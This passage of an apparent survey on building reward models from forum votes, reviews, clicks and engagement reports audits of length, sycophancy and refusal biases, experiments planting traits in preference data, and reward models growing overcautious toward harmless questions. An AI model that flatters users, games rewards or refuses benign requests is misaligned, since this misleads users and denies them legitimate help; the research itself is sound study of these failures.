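Here q is the quality of the answer, R the share of positive votes so far, L the answer's relative length and D its position, counted from 1 at the top. The model learns q for each answer, ν for each question, and λ and β for each community. If β were 2, the top position would add 1 to the sum and the third position 0.5. If an answer's other terms add up to zero, a vote on it would then have a 73% chance of being positive in the top position and a 62% chance in the third. After fitting the model, Liu and colleagues average its predictions over different positions and vote tallies while keeping the text fixed.

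The adjustment gives more weight to votes that an answer's position or earlier votes made less likely. In one constructed example, two answers receive three up-votes each, one always in first place and the other always in second. The lower answer gets the higher quality estimate, 0.486 against 0.466. In another, two answers in the same position both end with three up-votes and three down-votes. One receives all its up-votes first, while the other receives up-votes and down-votes alternately. The first answer's down-votes go against a favourable majority, so they count for more, and its estimate is lower, at −0.146 against −0.118.

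Liu and colleagues then reconstructed the sequence of votes in the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Mathematics sites showed strong herding but little sensitivity to position, while politics and philosophy sites showed the opposite. Nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so the team used two substitutes, the sentiment of readers' comments and helpfulness scores from the language model GPT-4o. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

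| Community | Raw votes vs GPT-4o | Adjusted votes vs GPT-4o | Raw votes vs comments | Adjusted votes vs comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

By this measure, the adjusted ranking beat both raw votes and an earlier correction for herding in about three quarters of the 120 communities, whichever substitute the team used. But agreement with the substitutes remained low, so either votes reflect little about quality even after adjustment, or the substitutes measure it poorly. The substitutes also aren't independent, because GPT-4o read the comments when it scored the answers. A better measure would be the judgments of people who see neither an item's position nor its vote count, which *GuessTheKarma* (2018) set out to collect with a game.

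The method also assumes that nothing except length influences both an answer's standing and the next vote, though an author's fame could easily influence both. The data don't record readers who looked at an answer without voting, so the correction covers how people vote but not whether they vote.

A reward model trained on raw totals would probably learn to favour traits associated with a high position, such as the brevity of early answers. A developer could build preference pairs from adjusted scores instead, but Liu and colleagues did not train a reward model on them, so the gain is unknown.

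### Who buys and who writes a review

A typical star rating comes from a shopper who wanted the product enough to buy it and then cared enough to review it. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, examined about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. Between 72% and 78% of the ratings in each category were four or five stars. Plotted from one star to five, the counts form a J, with a small peak at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall peak at five. Even when a product averaged three stars, most of its buyers loved or hated it and few found it average.

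To see what people think when nobody opts out, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them all to rate it on a website resembling Amazon's. The 60 who did gave it an average of 3.12 stars, against 3.54 on Amazon. About 10% of them chose one or five stars, compared with more than 60% of Amazon's reviewers. The researchers attribute the gap to purchasing bias, where people who expect to dislike a CD don't buy it, and under-reporting bias, where buyers with moderate opinions seldom write reviews.

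An invented example shows how the two biases combine. In a group of 1,000 people, the chance of buying a CD rises from 30% for those who would give it one star to 80% for those who would give it five. Among the buyers, half of those who would give it one or five stars write a review, compared with 10% of those who would give it two or four stars and 5% of those who would give it three.

| Opinion in stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
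|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Buyers | 30 | 80 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 3.3 |
| Reviewers | 15 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 3.6 |

The CD experiment is weak evidence for the whole explanation because it used only one album, which the students had not chosen. Aral learned from the researchers that the students could not see earlier ratings, so herding on Amazon may account for part of the difference. The pattern is common, however. For *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018) gathered more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, and Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive* describes many of them as extreme and predominantly positive.

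A reward model trained to predict stars would learn the opinions in the bottom row of the table. Its training data would contain four raves for every lukewarm review, although lukewarm opinions are four times as common as raves in the population. The model would probably also overrate products that only enthusiasts buy, since a niche album avoids the bad reviews that a heavily advertised one gets from disappointed buyers who weren't already fans. None of these studies tested either prediction on a reward model.

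The meaning of a star also changes over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers had become substantially more positive in five online marketplaces. In an earlier paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attributed at least 35–45% of the increase in one marketplace to lower standards among raters rather than better service. In their model, giving a bad rating leaves the rater worse off, and what counts as bad depends on what future customers infer from it. Once nearly everyone gets five stars, customers may read four stars as a complaint. A new feedback system in the same marketplace then provided a test. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when it became public.

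A developer who pools ratings from many years would therefore pair recent five-star items with older four-star items of equal quality. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer whatever distinguishes recent products or recent writing. Comparing only items from the same period would reduce this problem, but it could not separate good items from excellent ones when both received five stars.

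Biased ratings can still identify good sellers. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) uses a model based on eBay data to estimate that a buyer can identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy after 25 transactions. That accuracy depends on combining many ratings of one seller, whereas a reward model may have only one rating for each training text. It also depends on customers agreeing on which sellers are better. *Beyond the Stars* (2025) models customers who want opposite things and finds that average ratings come to represent taste instead of quality.

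### Clicks on a page of search results

People click far more often than they vote or write reviews, but a click shows only what someone opened, not what they looked at before clicking. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, used an eye tracker to record where people looked. They asked 34 students to answer ten questions with Google, such as where to find the route map for Greyhound buses. For 22 more students, they secretly altered some of the results pages, either swapping the top two results or reversing the whole list. Separate judges, who didn't know Google's order, ranked the results by how promising they looked.

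The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. To test whether this was simply because Google put the better result first, the researchers looked at cases where a student clicked only one of the two and the judges preferred one of them. In Google's normal order, students clicked the first result in 19 of the 20 cases where it was better, but clicked the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where it was better. After the researchers swapped the two results, students clicked the second in only 7 of the 17 cases where it was better. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because students relied on the search engine's ranking even after seeing a better alternative. The numbers are small, but Google's good ranking alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, since it persisted after the swap.

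Clicks also depended on the other results in the list. When the list was reversed, students clicked results that the judges ranked lower, with an average rank of 3.27 instead of 2.67. A click thus meant only that a result looked better than its neighbours.

The researchers therefore read clicks as comparisons. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, they have probably seen and rejected the second and fourth. This gives three preference pairs, with the third result preferred to the second, and the fifth preferred to both the second and the fourth. The first click gives no pair because there was no result above it to skip. In the first group of students, these pairs agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Agreement with the judges did not fall significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. When judges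 read the pages rather than just the summaries on the results page, agreement was 78.2%.

Other rules that seem equally reasonable did worse. Preferring a later click to an earlier one was right 67% of the time in the first group but only 29% when the list was reversed. Preferring a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it was right 84% of the time in the first group, but it would have been right 62% of the time even if users had always clicked the top result without reading the results.

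A reward model trained on raw clicks would partly learn to imitate the ranking that was on the screen. The comparison rule avoids this, but it makes the lower result the winner in every pair, and Joachims and colleagues did not examine how this affects a trained model. If lower results tend to be longer, length will correlate with winning even if users don't care about it. SHP has the same structure, because its preferred comment is always the later one. Late comments often refer to earlier ones, so a reward model could learn to score phrases like "as others have said" higher. The comparison rule also needs a list of results, so it can't be used with a chatbot that shows only one reply.

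### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Even accurate click comparisons show only what people chose, which may differ from what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter, now X. The platform's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, plus the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

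The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the newest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
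| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own live trials that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users valued the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and they valued the political ones less. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have missed the decline on political content.

Of the studies in this section, this audit comes closest to observing a trained reward model, because Twitter's algorithm had learned to predict engagement and selected tweets that scored well. It could only choose among tweets that people had already written. A language model trained on the same signals could write new ones, which might be even angrier, but the audit provides no evidence on that. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users, and the audit captured each person's feed at a single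 moment.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 US users and described engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A reward model trained on these answers would probably learn to prefer one-sided content for each side's readers. In another variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility towards opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own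 side.

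## Audits of what preference datasets reward

The Twitter audit asked 806 users what they thought of their feeds. A developer with a file of old votes cannot question the voters, but can compare the winning outputs with the losing ones. If the winners tend to be longer, ruder or more flattering, a reward model trained on the file may score those traits higher. This comparison takes far less time and compute than training a policy and observing its behavior.

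### Counting one feature: length

The simplest audit picks a feature and counts how often the preferred output has more of it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) did this for length in three datasets. One consisted of 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers labelled by upvotes. Another came from WebGPT, where human annotators compared long answers to open-ended questions. The third, RLCD, had no human labels because a language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions to make one helpful and the other unhelpful.

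| | Stack Exchange votes | WebGPT annotators | RLCD, generated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer output preferred | 59.6% | 55.7% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 70% | 61.5% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Always picking the longer answer would match the Stack Exchange votes almost 60% of the time, and the trained reward model matched them only 70% of the time. If short answers gained votes by being posted earlier, that gain was evidently too small to cancel the advantage of long answers.

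An audit that only counts how often labels favour longer answers can understate how much a reward model will rely on length. In the WebGPT column, the labels favour longer answers by less than six points, yet the reward model's scores track length more closely than in any other column. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the model predicted each training pair. Its confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The model learned length easily but had difficulty learning anything else from the labels, so a slight imbalance towards length came to dominate its scores.

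The researchers also trained policies. On Stack Exchange questions, the average output grew from 203 to 257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and language models acting as judges preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 58% of the time. A policy rewarded only for length did just as well, at 59%. The judges may favor longer answers, since picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy won 57% of comparisons.

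In Singhal and colleagues' audit, upvotes did no worse than purpose-made labels. About 53% of the reward gain on Stack Exchange was unrelated to length, compared with 2% on WebGPT, although the Stack Exchange outputs had little room to grow because they were already near the length limit. When the researchers discarded pairs until long and short answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length on Stack Exchange fell to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than before training, averaging 148 tokens, and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. Accuracy on held-out votes dropped to 61.9%, but this is weak evidence against balancing if those votes also favored longer answers. Balancing barely helped on RLCD, where the correlation was still 0.62.

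Developers have since worked to remove the preference for length, and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They had each model choose between a correct answer and a wrong one, then repeated the test with the correct answer padded from about 170 words to about 480. A model indifferent to length should pick the correct answer equally often both times. An older model picked it more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the bias, picked it less often, so padding a correct answer could make them prefer a shorter wrong one.

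Removing one bias can also strengthen another, because a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may gain it from a correlated trait. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this risk and lists other candidates, including overconfidence, agreement with the user and invented supporting details. An audit that measures only length would miss all of these, as well as formatting, another candidate that the WorldPM study in the next section examines together with length.

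### Finding features nobody listed in advance

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built a method that proposes the features automatically. They first released it in October 2025 and applied it to seven datasets, including Reddit votes from the Stanford Human Preferences collection and votes from LMArena. On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two chatbots and votes for one. The site collects these votes to rank the chatbots, so they become borrowed labels when someone trains a reward model on them.

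The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. The result holds information about how the two texts differ, but people can't interpret the numbers directly. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct the difference from a set of 32 features, of which it may use about four for any pair. Because so few are allowed at once, each feature tends to capture one recognisable contrast, such as emojis against no emojis. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of the trait and negative if response B does.

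Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of how the responses differ. Another model marks which response in each of 300 new pairs better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if those marks correlate with the feature's values beyond chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

The labels enter only in the last step, a regression:

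P(A preferred) = logistic(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both in standard deviations. Suppose that α is 0, β is 0.2, γ is 0.3, and A is one standard deviation longer than B. A has a 57% chance of winning if the two are equally slangy, and a 62% chance if A is also one standard deviation slangier. Including ℓ matters because slangy comments are often short. If short comments usually lose, a raw count could make it look as if readers dislike slang when they only dislike short comments.

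The first two steps use no labels. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways in which paired responses differ. If both responses in every pair are equally secular, even a large number of votes can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional advice. The regression then identifies the expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response won.

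PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, asking them to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four replies with deliberately different values, and these differ in content, such as luxury versus budget travel. A developer could discover this difference before paying for any labels, but someone who borrows labels from a forum cannot choose how the replies differ because its members have already written them.

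### What Reddit and LMArena votes favour

For each feature, Movva and colleagues report how much the predicted chance of winning rises, at equal length, when a response has more of the trait than its rival. On Reddit it rose by

- 10 percentage points for anecdotes or encouragement in place of actionable guidance,
- 8 for a definitive, unqualified answer,
- 7 for slang or informal language,
- 3 for a joke or one-liner in place of advice.

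The joke effect is the least certain. Only 12 of the 25 features found on Reddit predicted votes with statistical significance. Twelve features have effects of six points or more, so the joke feature probably isn't among the significant ones. Better evidence that Reddit voters like jokes comes from a separate comparison across datasets, described below.

On LMArena, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering the chance of winning by 31 points. Cautious, noncommittal framing lowered it by 21 points and avoiding sexual content by 14, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct. The user had asked for something toxic and voted for the chatbot that complied over the one that declined. The preference for sexual content remained when they removed every pair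 containing an explicit refusal.

Recruited annotators often leaned the other way.

| Trait | Votes | Recruited annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement instead of guidance | Reddit +10 | Community Alignment: steps to take instead of "mindset" advice, +17 |
| Definitive answers | Reddit +8 | PRISM: definitive opinions instead of neutrality, −8 |
| Informal language | Reddit +7 | PRISM: neutral, formal tone, +9 |
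| Refusing requests | LMArena −31 | HH-RLHF: going along with violent or illegal requests, −14 |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. Because each dataset has its own autoencoder, the traits in a row are similar but not identical. To compare the datasets on the same traits, the team chose 12 general ones and had a language model mark which response showed more of each, in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which was the most disliked trait in PRISM. Reddit voters liked a critical stance that stresses harms, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked it.

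HH-RLHF's annotators, like Reddit's voters, preferred direct answers and marked down uncertainty by 14 points, so the split isn't simply between careful annotators and careless voters. PRISM's preference for neutrality is probably due partly to its topics, which include abortion and religion. People may not want the kind of firm answer on these topics that they want about a leaking tap. A developer who mixes these datasets would still train a reward model on opposite preferences about the same trait, which is another case of hidden context.

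### How far the descriptions can be trusted

Movva and colleagues checked their features against 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment annotators. At least one of the four active features matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly picked features. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive features helpful. A rival method, in which a language model reads pairs and proposes principles, produced fewer significant features and did not find the preference for unsafe replies on LMArena.

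The features still leave out much of what a reward model learns. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the Reddit features scored 0.72 and a reward model trained on the same votes scored 0.83. The features therefore don't account for about a third of the model's improvement over guessing. In HH-RLHF, they don't account for 70% of it. The missing part could be harmless, such as whether an answer fits its question, which the autoencoder can hardly detect because it never receives the prompt. It could also include undiscovered biases.

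Short descriptions can also mislead. The two strongest traits on Reddit are concise, direct advice (+31) and a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote (+29). Voters seem to prefer anecdotes to guidance (+10) but also general advice to anecdotes (+7). These preferences need not conflict, since each feature may be active in different kinds of thread, but a developer who read only one line of the list would get the wrong idea. The researchers recommend reading the underlying pairs.

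In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Reading the pairs suggests that annotators disliked irrelevance. For example, when somebody asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, one reply opened with a lecture on renting clothes. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to a question about home insulation, where it is relevant.

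These effects are all correlations. Slang, for example, may predict winning on Reddit only because the winner in the Stanford dataset is always the later comment, and later comments may be chattier. The cause makes little difference to what a reward model learns, but the correlation alone doesn't show that Reddit users like slang.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may decide those votes and embeddings barely capture it. We can therefore learn little from their results about Stack Overflow, or about whether voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

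### Flipping a thousand labels

To test whether the refusal feature matters for training, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena votes and evaluated it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It chose the right response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe replies. When they swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained again, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Scores on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

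This is stronger evidence than the regression, because changing the labels changed the model's behaviour. It also shows how few labels can be responsible for that behaviour, since the two LMArena releases used hold roughly 240,000 votes before filtering. But the repaired model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong, and nobody trained a policy on it.

The users whose votes were flipped probably did want the reply they voted for, and some may have typed a forbidden request to find out which chatbot would comply. The developer is overruling them on grounds of safety, not correcting mistakes. The flips also change the ranking. Of 30 chatbots, 16 moved by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

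In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also tested the trained policy. They audited Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, with a similar technique and found signs that it would weaken a model's safeguards. A model trained on it did become less resistant to jailbreaks. In a controlled test, they planted a trait, such as overconfidence or forced cheerfulness, in the data for 5% of prompts, and the trained policy learned it. Even a rare trait in a dataset can therefore affect behaviour, which is a reason for audits to examine weaker features too.

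### Agreement, warranted and unwarranted

Some traits are good or bad depending on the facts. Agreement is sycophantic only if the user is wrong, so a feature called "agrees with the user" would mix sycophancy with warranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Suppose a user's landlord ignored black mould until a child fell ill, and the user plans to wreck the landlord's ratings using several fake accounts. A good reply sympathises but objects to the fake accounts, while a sycophantic one endorses the whole plan.

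The Meta researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the roughly 42,000 in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments matched human labels about 92% of the time. The first three rows below give the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two rows give the same difference for outright errors.

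| Percentage points | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Agrees when it should not | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Challenges when it should not | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is correct. These findings weaken the popular view that people simply vote for flattery. People also disliked replies that challenged a valid claim, so some of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being corrected when right.

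The exception is LMArena, where voters favoured the more agreeable reply to invalid moral claims by 23 points. Its margin also grew from 8 points when a mistake would matter little to 16 when it would matter a lot. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who judge replies to their own prompts reward shared misconceptions, as LMArena's users do. However, Community Alignment's annotators also began their own conversations, and they leaned slightly the other way. The task may matter more than who wrote the prompt, since LMArena visitors are picking a favourite while Community Alignment's annotators are taking part in a study of values.

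Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so the effect of a two-point excess of wrongful agreement is unknown. It could be larger than expected from such a small excess, because a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even if the labels favour it mostly when the user is right. Optimisation could then amplify this tendency.

The same researchers tested two other possible sources of sycophancy. They trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose grading rules emphasised values such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules emphasised the opposite values. They also placed a short profile of the user before the question, which raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models without any training. Sycophancy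 in a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its preference data was the cause.

### Whether a taste for jokes is a defect

The Reddit pairs in the audit come from many subreddits, with at most 1,000 from each, so the joke effect is an average over communities with very different customs. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied 15 subreddits separately. They collected 75,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, half from the top 5% of scores in their subreddit and half from the bottom 70%, and tested how well various models could tell the two groups apart.

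Whether a trait predicted a higher or lower score depended on the kind of community. Polite, supportive language was the best predictor of a high score in advice forums but predicted lower scores in gaming, science and politics. Writing about oneself predicted higher scores in advice forums and lower scores in science, while asking questions did the reverse. People in advice forums may have come for encouragement rather than guidance, although the audit's wording makes offering it sound like a fault.

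Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini (all now old), when prompted without examples or special instructions, rejected over 80% of the comments that communities had valued. The models marked down short, witty or profane comments as low effort, and failed to recognise inside jokes in gaming forums. A filter built on such a model would strip a forum dataset of jokes and much else that members liked. A small text classifier trained on the votes scored 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the best prompted model, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing.

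The preference for jokes is therefore at least partly specific to particular forums. In a thread, one person asks and perhaps thousands read, most of whom don't have the problem. These readers lose nothing when a joke outranks the advice, and the person asking can still scroll down to find it. A chatbot's user gets only one reply, so if that reply is a joke, there is no advice further down the page. The votes can accurately record what readers enjoyed and still be a bad guide to what that user needs, in which case the defect is in how the votes were reused.

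The votes may also exaggerate how much the readers themselves like jokes. A one-liner takes two seconds to read, so it can collect votes before anyone has finished reading a careful answer, and later voters may then follow the early votes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that timing and bandwagons affect their scores, and neither their study nor the audit by Movva and colleagues can separate a liking for jokes from the effect of how quickly people can vote on them.

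Telling a reward model which subreddit a comment came from may add little. In the VASTU tests, a single classifier trained on all 15 communities scored 0.73, almost as high as the average of 15 classifiers trained separately, so a comment's wording is probably a good clue to which community it came from. After training, the developer has the harder problem of deciding which forum's customs should apply when someone asks a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract.

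## Training experiments with forum votes and citation counts

Auditing a set of labels can suggest what a reward model will learn from them, but a developer has to train one to find out what it is good for. Researchers have trained reward models on as many as 15 million pairs of forum answers, and one group has done something similar with citation counts. Models trained on votes recognise correct answers well but are much worse at predicting which chatbot reply people will like. So far, researchers have mainly used votes for a first stage of training, before training the reward model on a smaller set of purpose-made labels.

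### Votes as preparation for better labels

The idea goes back to Askell and colleagues, who trained their reward models in three stages. They started with an ordinary language model, trained it on millions of borrowed pairs, and then trained it on a small set of labels made for a specific task. They wanted to know whether the second stage would let a developer use fewer of these expensive labels in the third.

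The borrowed data consisted of about 8.3 million pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and repaired Wikipedia vandalism. For Reddit, the team hand-picked the subreddits it considered best and left out one about moral disputes because a final task drew on similar material. The final tasks were to choose the summary annotators preferred, choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and make five kinds of moral judgment.

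When the last stage used only 500 pairs, the middle stage clearly raised accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters but had no noticeable effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. Votes could therefore replace some task-specific labels, even on tasks that did not resemble a forum.

Something other than the voters' exact ranking of answers probably carried over. When the team trained only on which answer had won, the middle stage helped at first but eventually made the model worse than one that skipped it. The harm disappeared when the team also trained the model to predict the winning answer word by word. Askell and colleagues suspect that comparisons alone teach trivial features such as length, and that predicting text forces the model to learn something more substantial.

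Splitting each pair into a "good" and a "bad" statement also helped, by about 5 percentage points with 500 final pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers think this is because a model that has learned one ranking must unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. They tested this with meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. The more the order in the middle stage differed from the final one, the more final examples the model needed. The split labels worked better than a badly scrambled order but worse than a slightly scrambled one, so a borrowed ranking is worth keeping only if it roughly matches the one the developer wants.

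### Votes on human answers, tested on AI answers

Forum voters judge text written by people, but a chatbot's reward model has to judge text written by machines. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft showed that a reward model trained on forum votes can do this badly. They trained a small reward model (220 million parameters) on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. They then had AI systems answer 500 difficult research questions and asked at least three annotators to compare each pair of answers.

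The reward model agreed with the annotators' majority 38.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. It did worst on the easiest comparison, between GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT, where annotators preferred GPT-4 in 94% of pairs and the model agreed with them on only 28%.

The team then added training pairs in which one answer was better by construction. They called the principles behind these pairs axioms.

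| Training pairs, each row adding to the one above | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 38.3% |
| On-topic answers beat answers to a related question | 34.2% |
| AI answers written with search results beat those written without | 56.5% |
| Accurate AI answers beat deliberately corrupted ones, and relevant sources beat irrelevant ones | 65.9% |
| A merger of the two top-voted answers beats lower-voted answers | 66.8% |

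Rosset and colleagues attribute the failure of votes to noise, the shortage of off-topic answers on Stack Exchange and the different style of AI-written text. Noise is an unlikely cause, since it would pull agreement towards 50% rather than below it. Adding off-topic answers made agreement slightly worse. Style is the remaining explanation, and agreement jumped once the training data included AI-written answers. The vote-trained model had probably learned to recognise a good forum post, and the better chatbot's answers looked less like one.

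Model size may also matter, because 220 million parameters is well below the size at which Askell and colleagues saw any benefit from votes. But Rosset and colleagues also tested a public 7-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had trained on Stack Exchange. On human comparisons of answers from WebGPT, an AI system that searches the web, it was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 56.7% for always picking the longer answer.

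### Which forum's votes are worth borrowing

Two years later, votes transferred much better. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each of three forums, using 800,000 pairs per forum. The researchers, most of them from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, then tested the models on several benchmarks. A benchmark for reward models is a collection of answer pairs with a key marking the better answer, and the score is the percentage of pairs on which the model's choice matches the key.

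| Training data | LMArena votes | Questions with a correct answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM, an existing public reward model | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench both mix chat, coding, mathematics and safety. Stack Exchange was the best forum on every test and came close to ArmoRM on most. Votes on mathematics questions alone, or from Stack Overflow alone, did nearly as well as votes on everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that people's preferences carry over from one subject to another. However, all Stack Exchange sites share the same software, rules and reputation system, so the result shows only that the topic hardly matters within that system. The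 gap between Stack Exchange and Reddit shows that the choice of forum matters a great deal.

The team paired answers using a crude score, which was upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted the answer. It made no allowance for posting time. Training only on pairs with a gap of 11 or more votes gave a higher RewardBench score than training only on gaps of one or two (85.2 against 79.9), but a lower RM-Bench score (71.1 against 75.2). The large vote ratios that SHP's creators recommend may therefore matter less than they seem to, although a gap of 11 votes is not the same as a ratio of two to one.

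### What 15 million pairs taught

Wang and colleagues then collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, every usable one they could get, and trained models of three sizes on them, showing each pair once. During training, they tracked the models' loss on benchmarks made by others. This loss fell when a model assigned more probability to the answers in the benchmark's key.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
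|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic or incomplete answers | Improved steadily | Improved steadily | Improved steadily |
| Questions with a correct answer | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved on all six |
| Subjective preference | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The first row matters for reward hacking, because a policy can exploit a reward model that gives high scores to polished answers with mistakes in them. Training on more votes made the reward models less prone to this error. In the second row, the 72-billion-parameter model got better at picking correct answers in coding, mathematics and graduate-level science, even though its training data didn't label which forum answers were correct. Stack Exchange users presumably vote for answers that work, and only the largest model could make full use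 of that signal.

The two larger models soon scored above 90% on one safety test, but late in training they got worse at handling harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues describe this as growing caution, and suggest that even a harmless-seeming question, such as one about weapons in a video game, might lead a model to reveal knowledge that applies to real weapons.

### Learning length first and content later

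The WorldPM team also tracked how the models used answer length during training. They split held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won and 57% of those where the shorter one had. A model that ignored length should do about equally well on both groups if they are equally hard, while one that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

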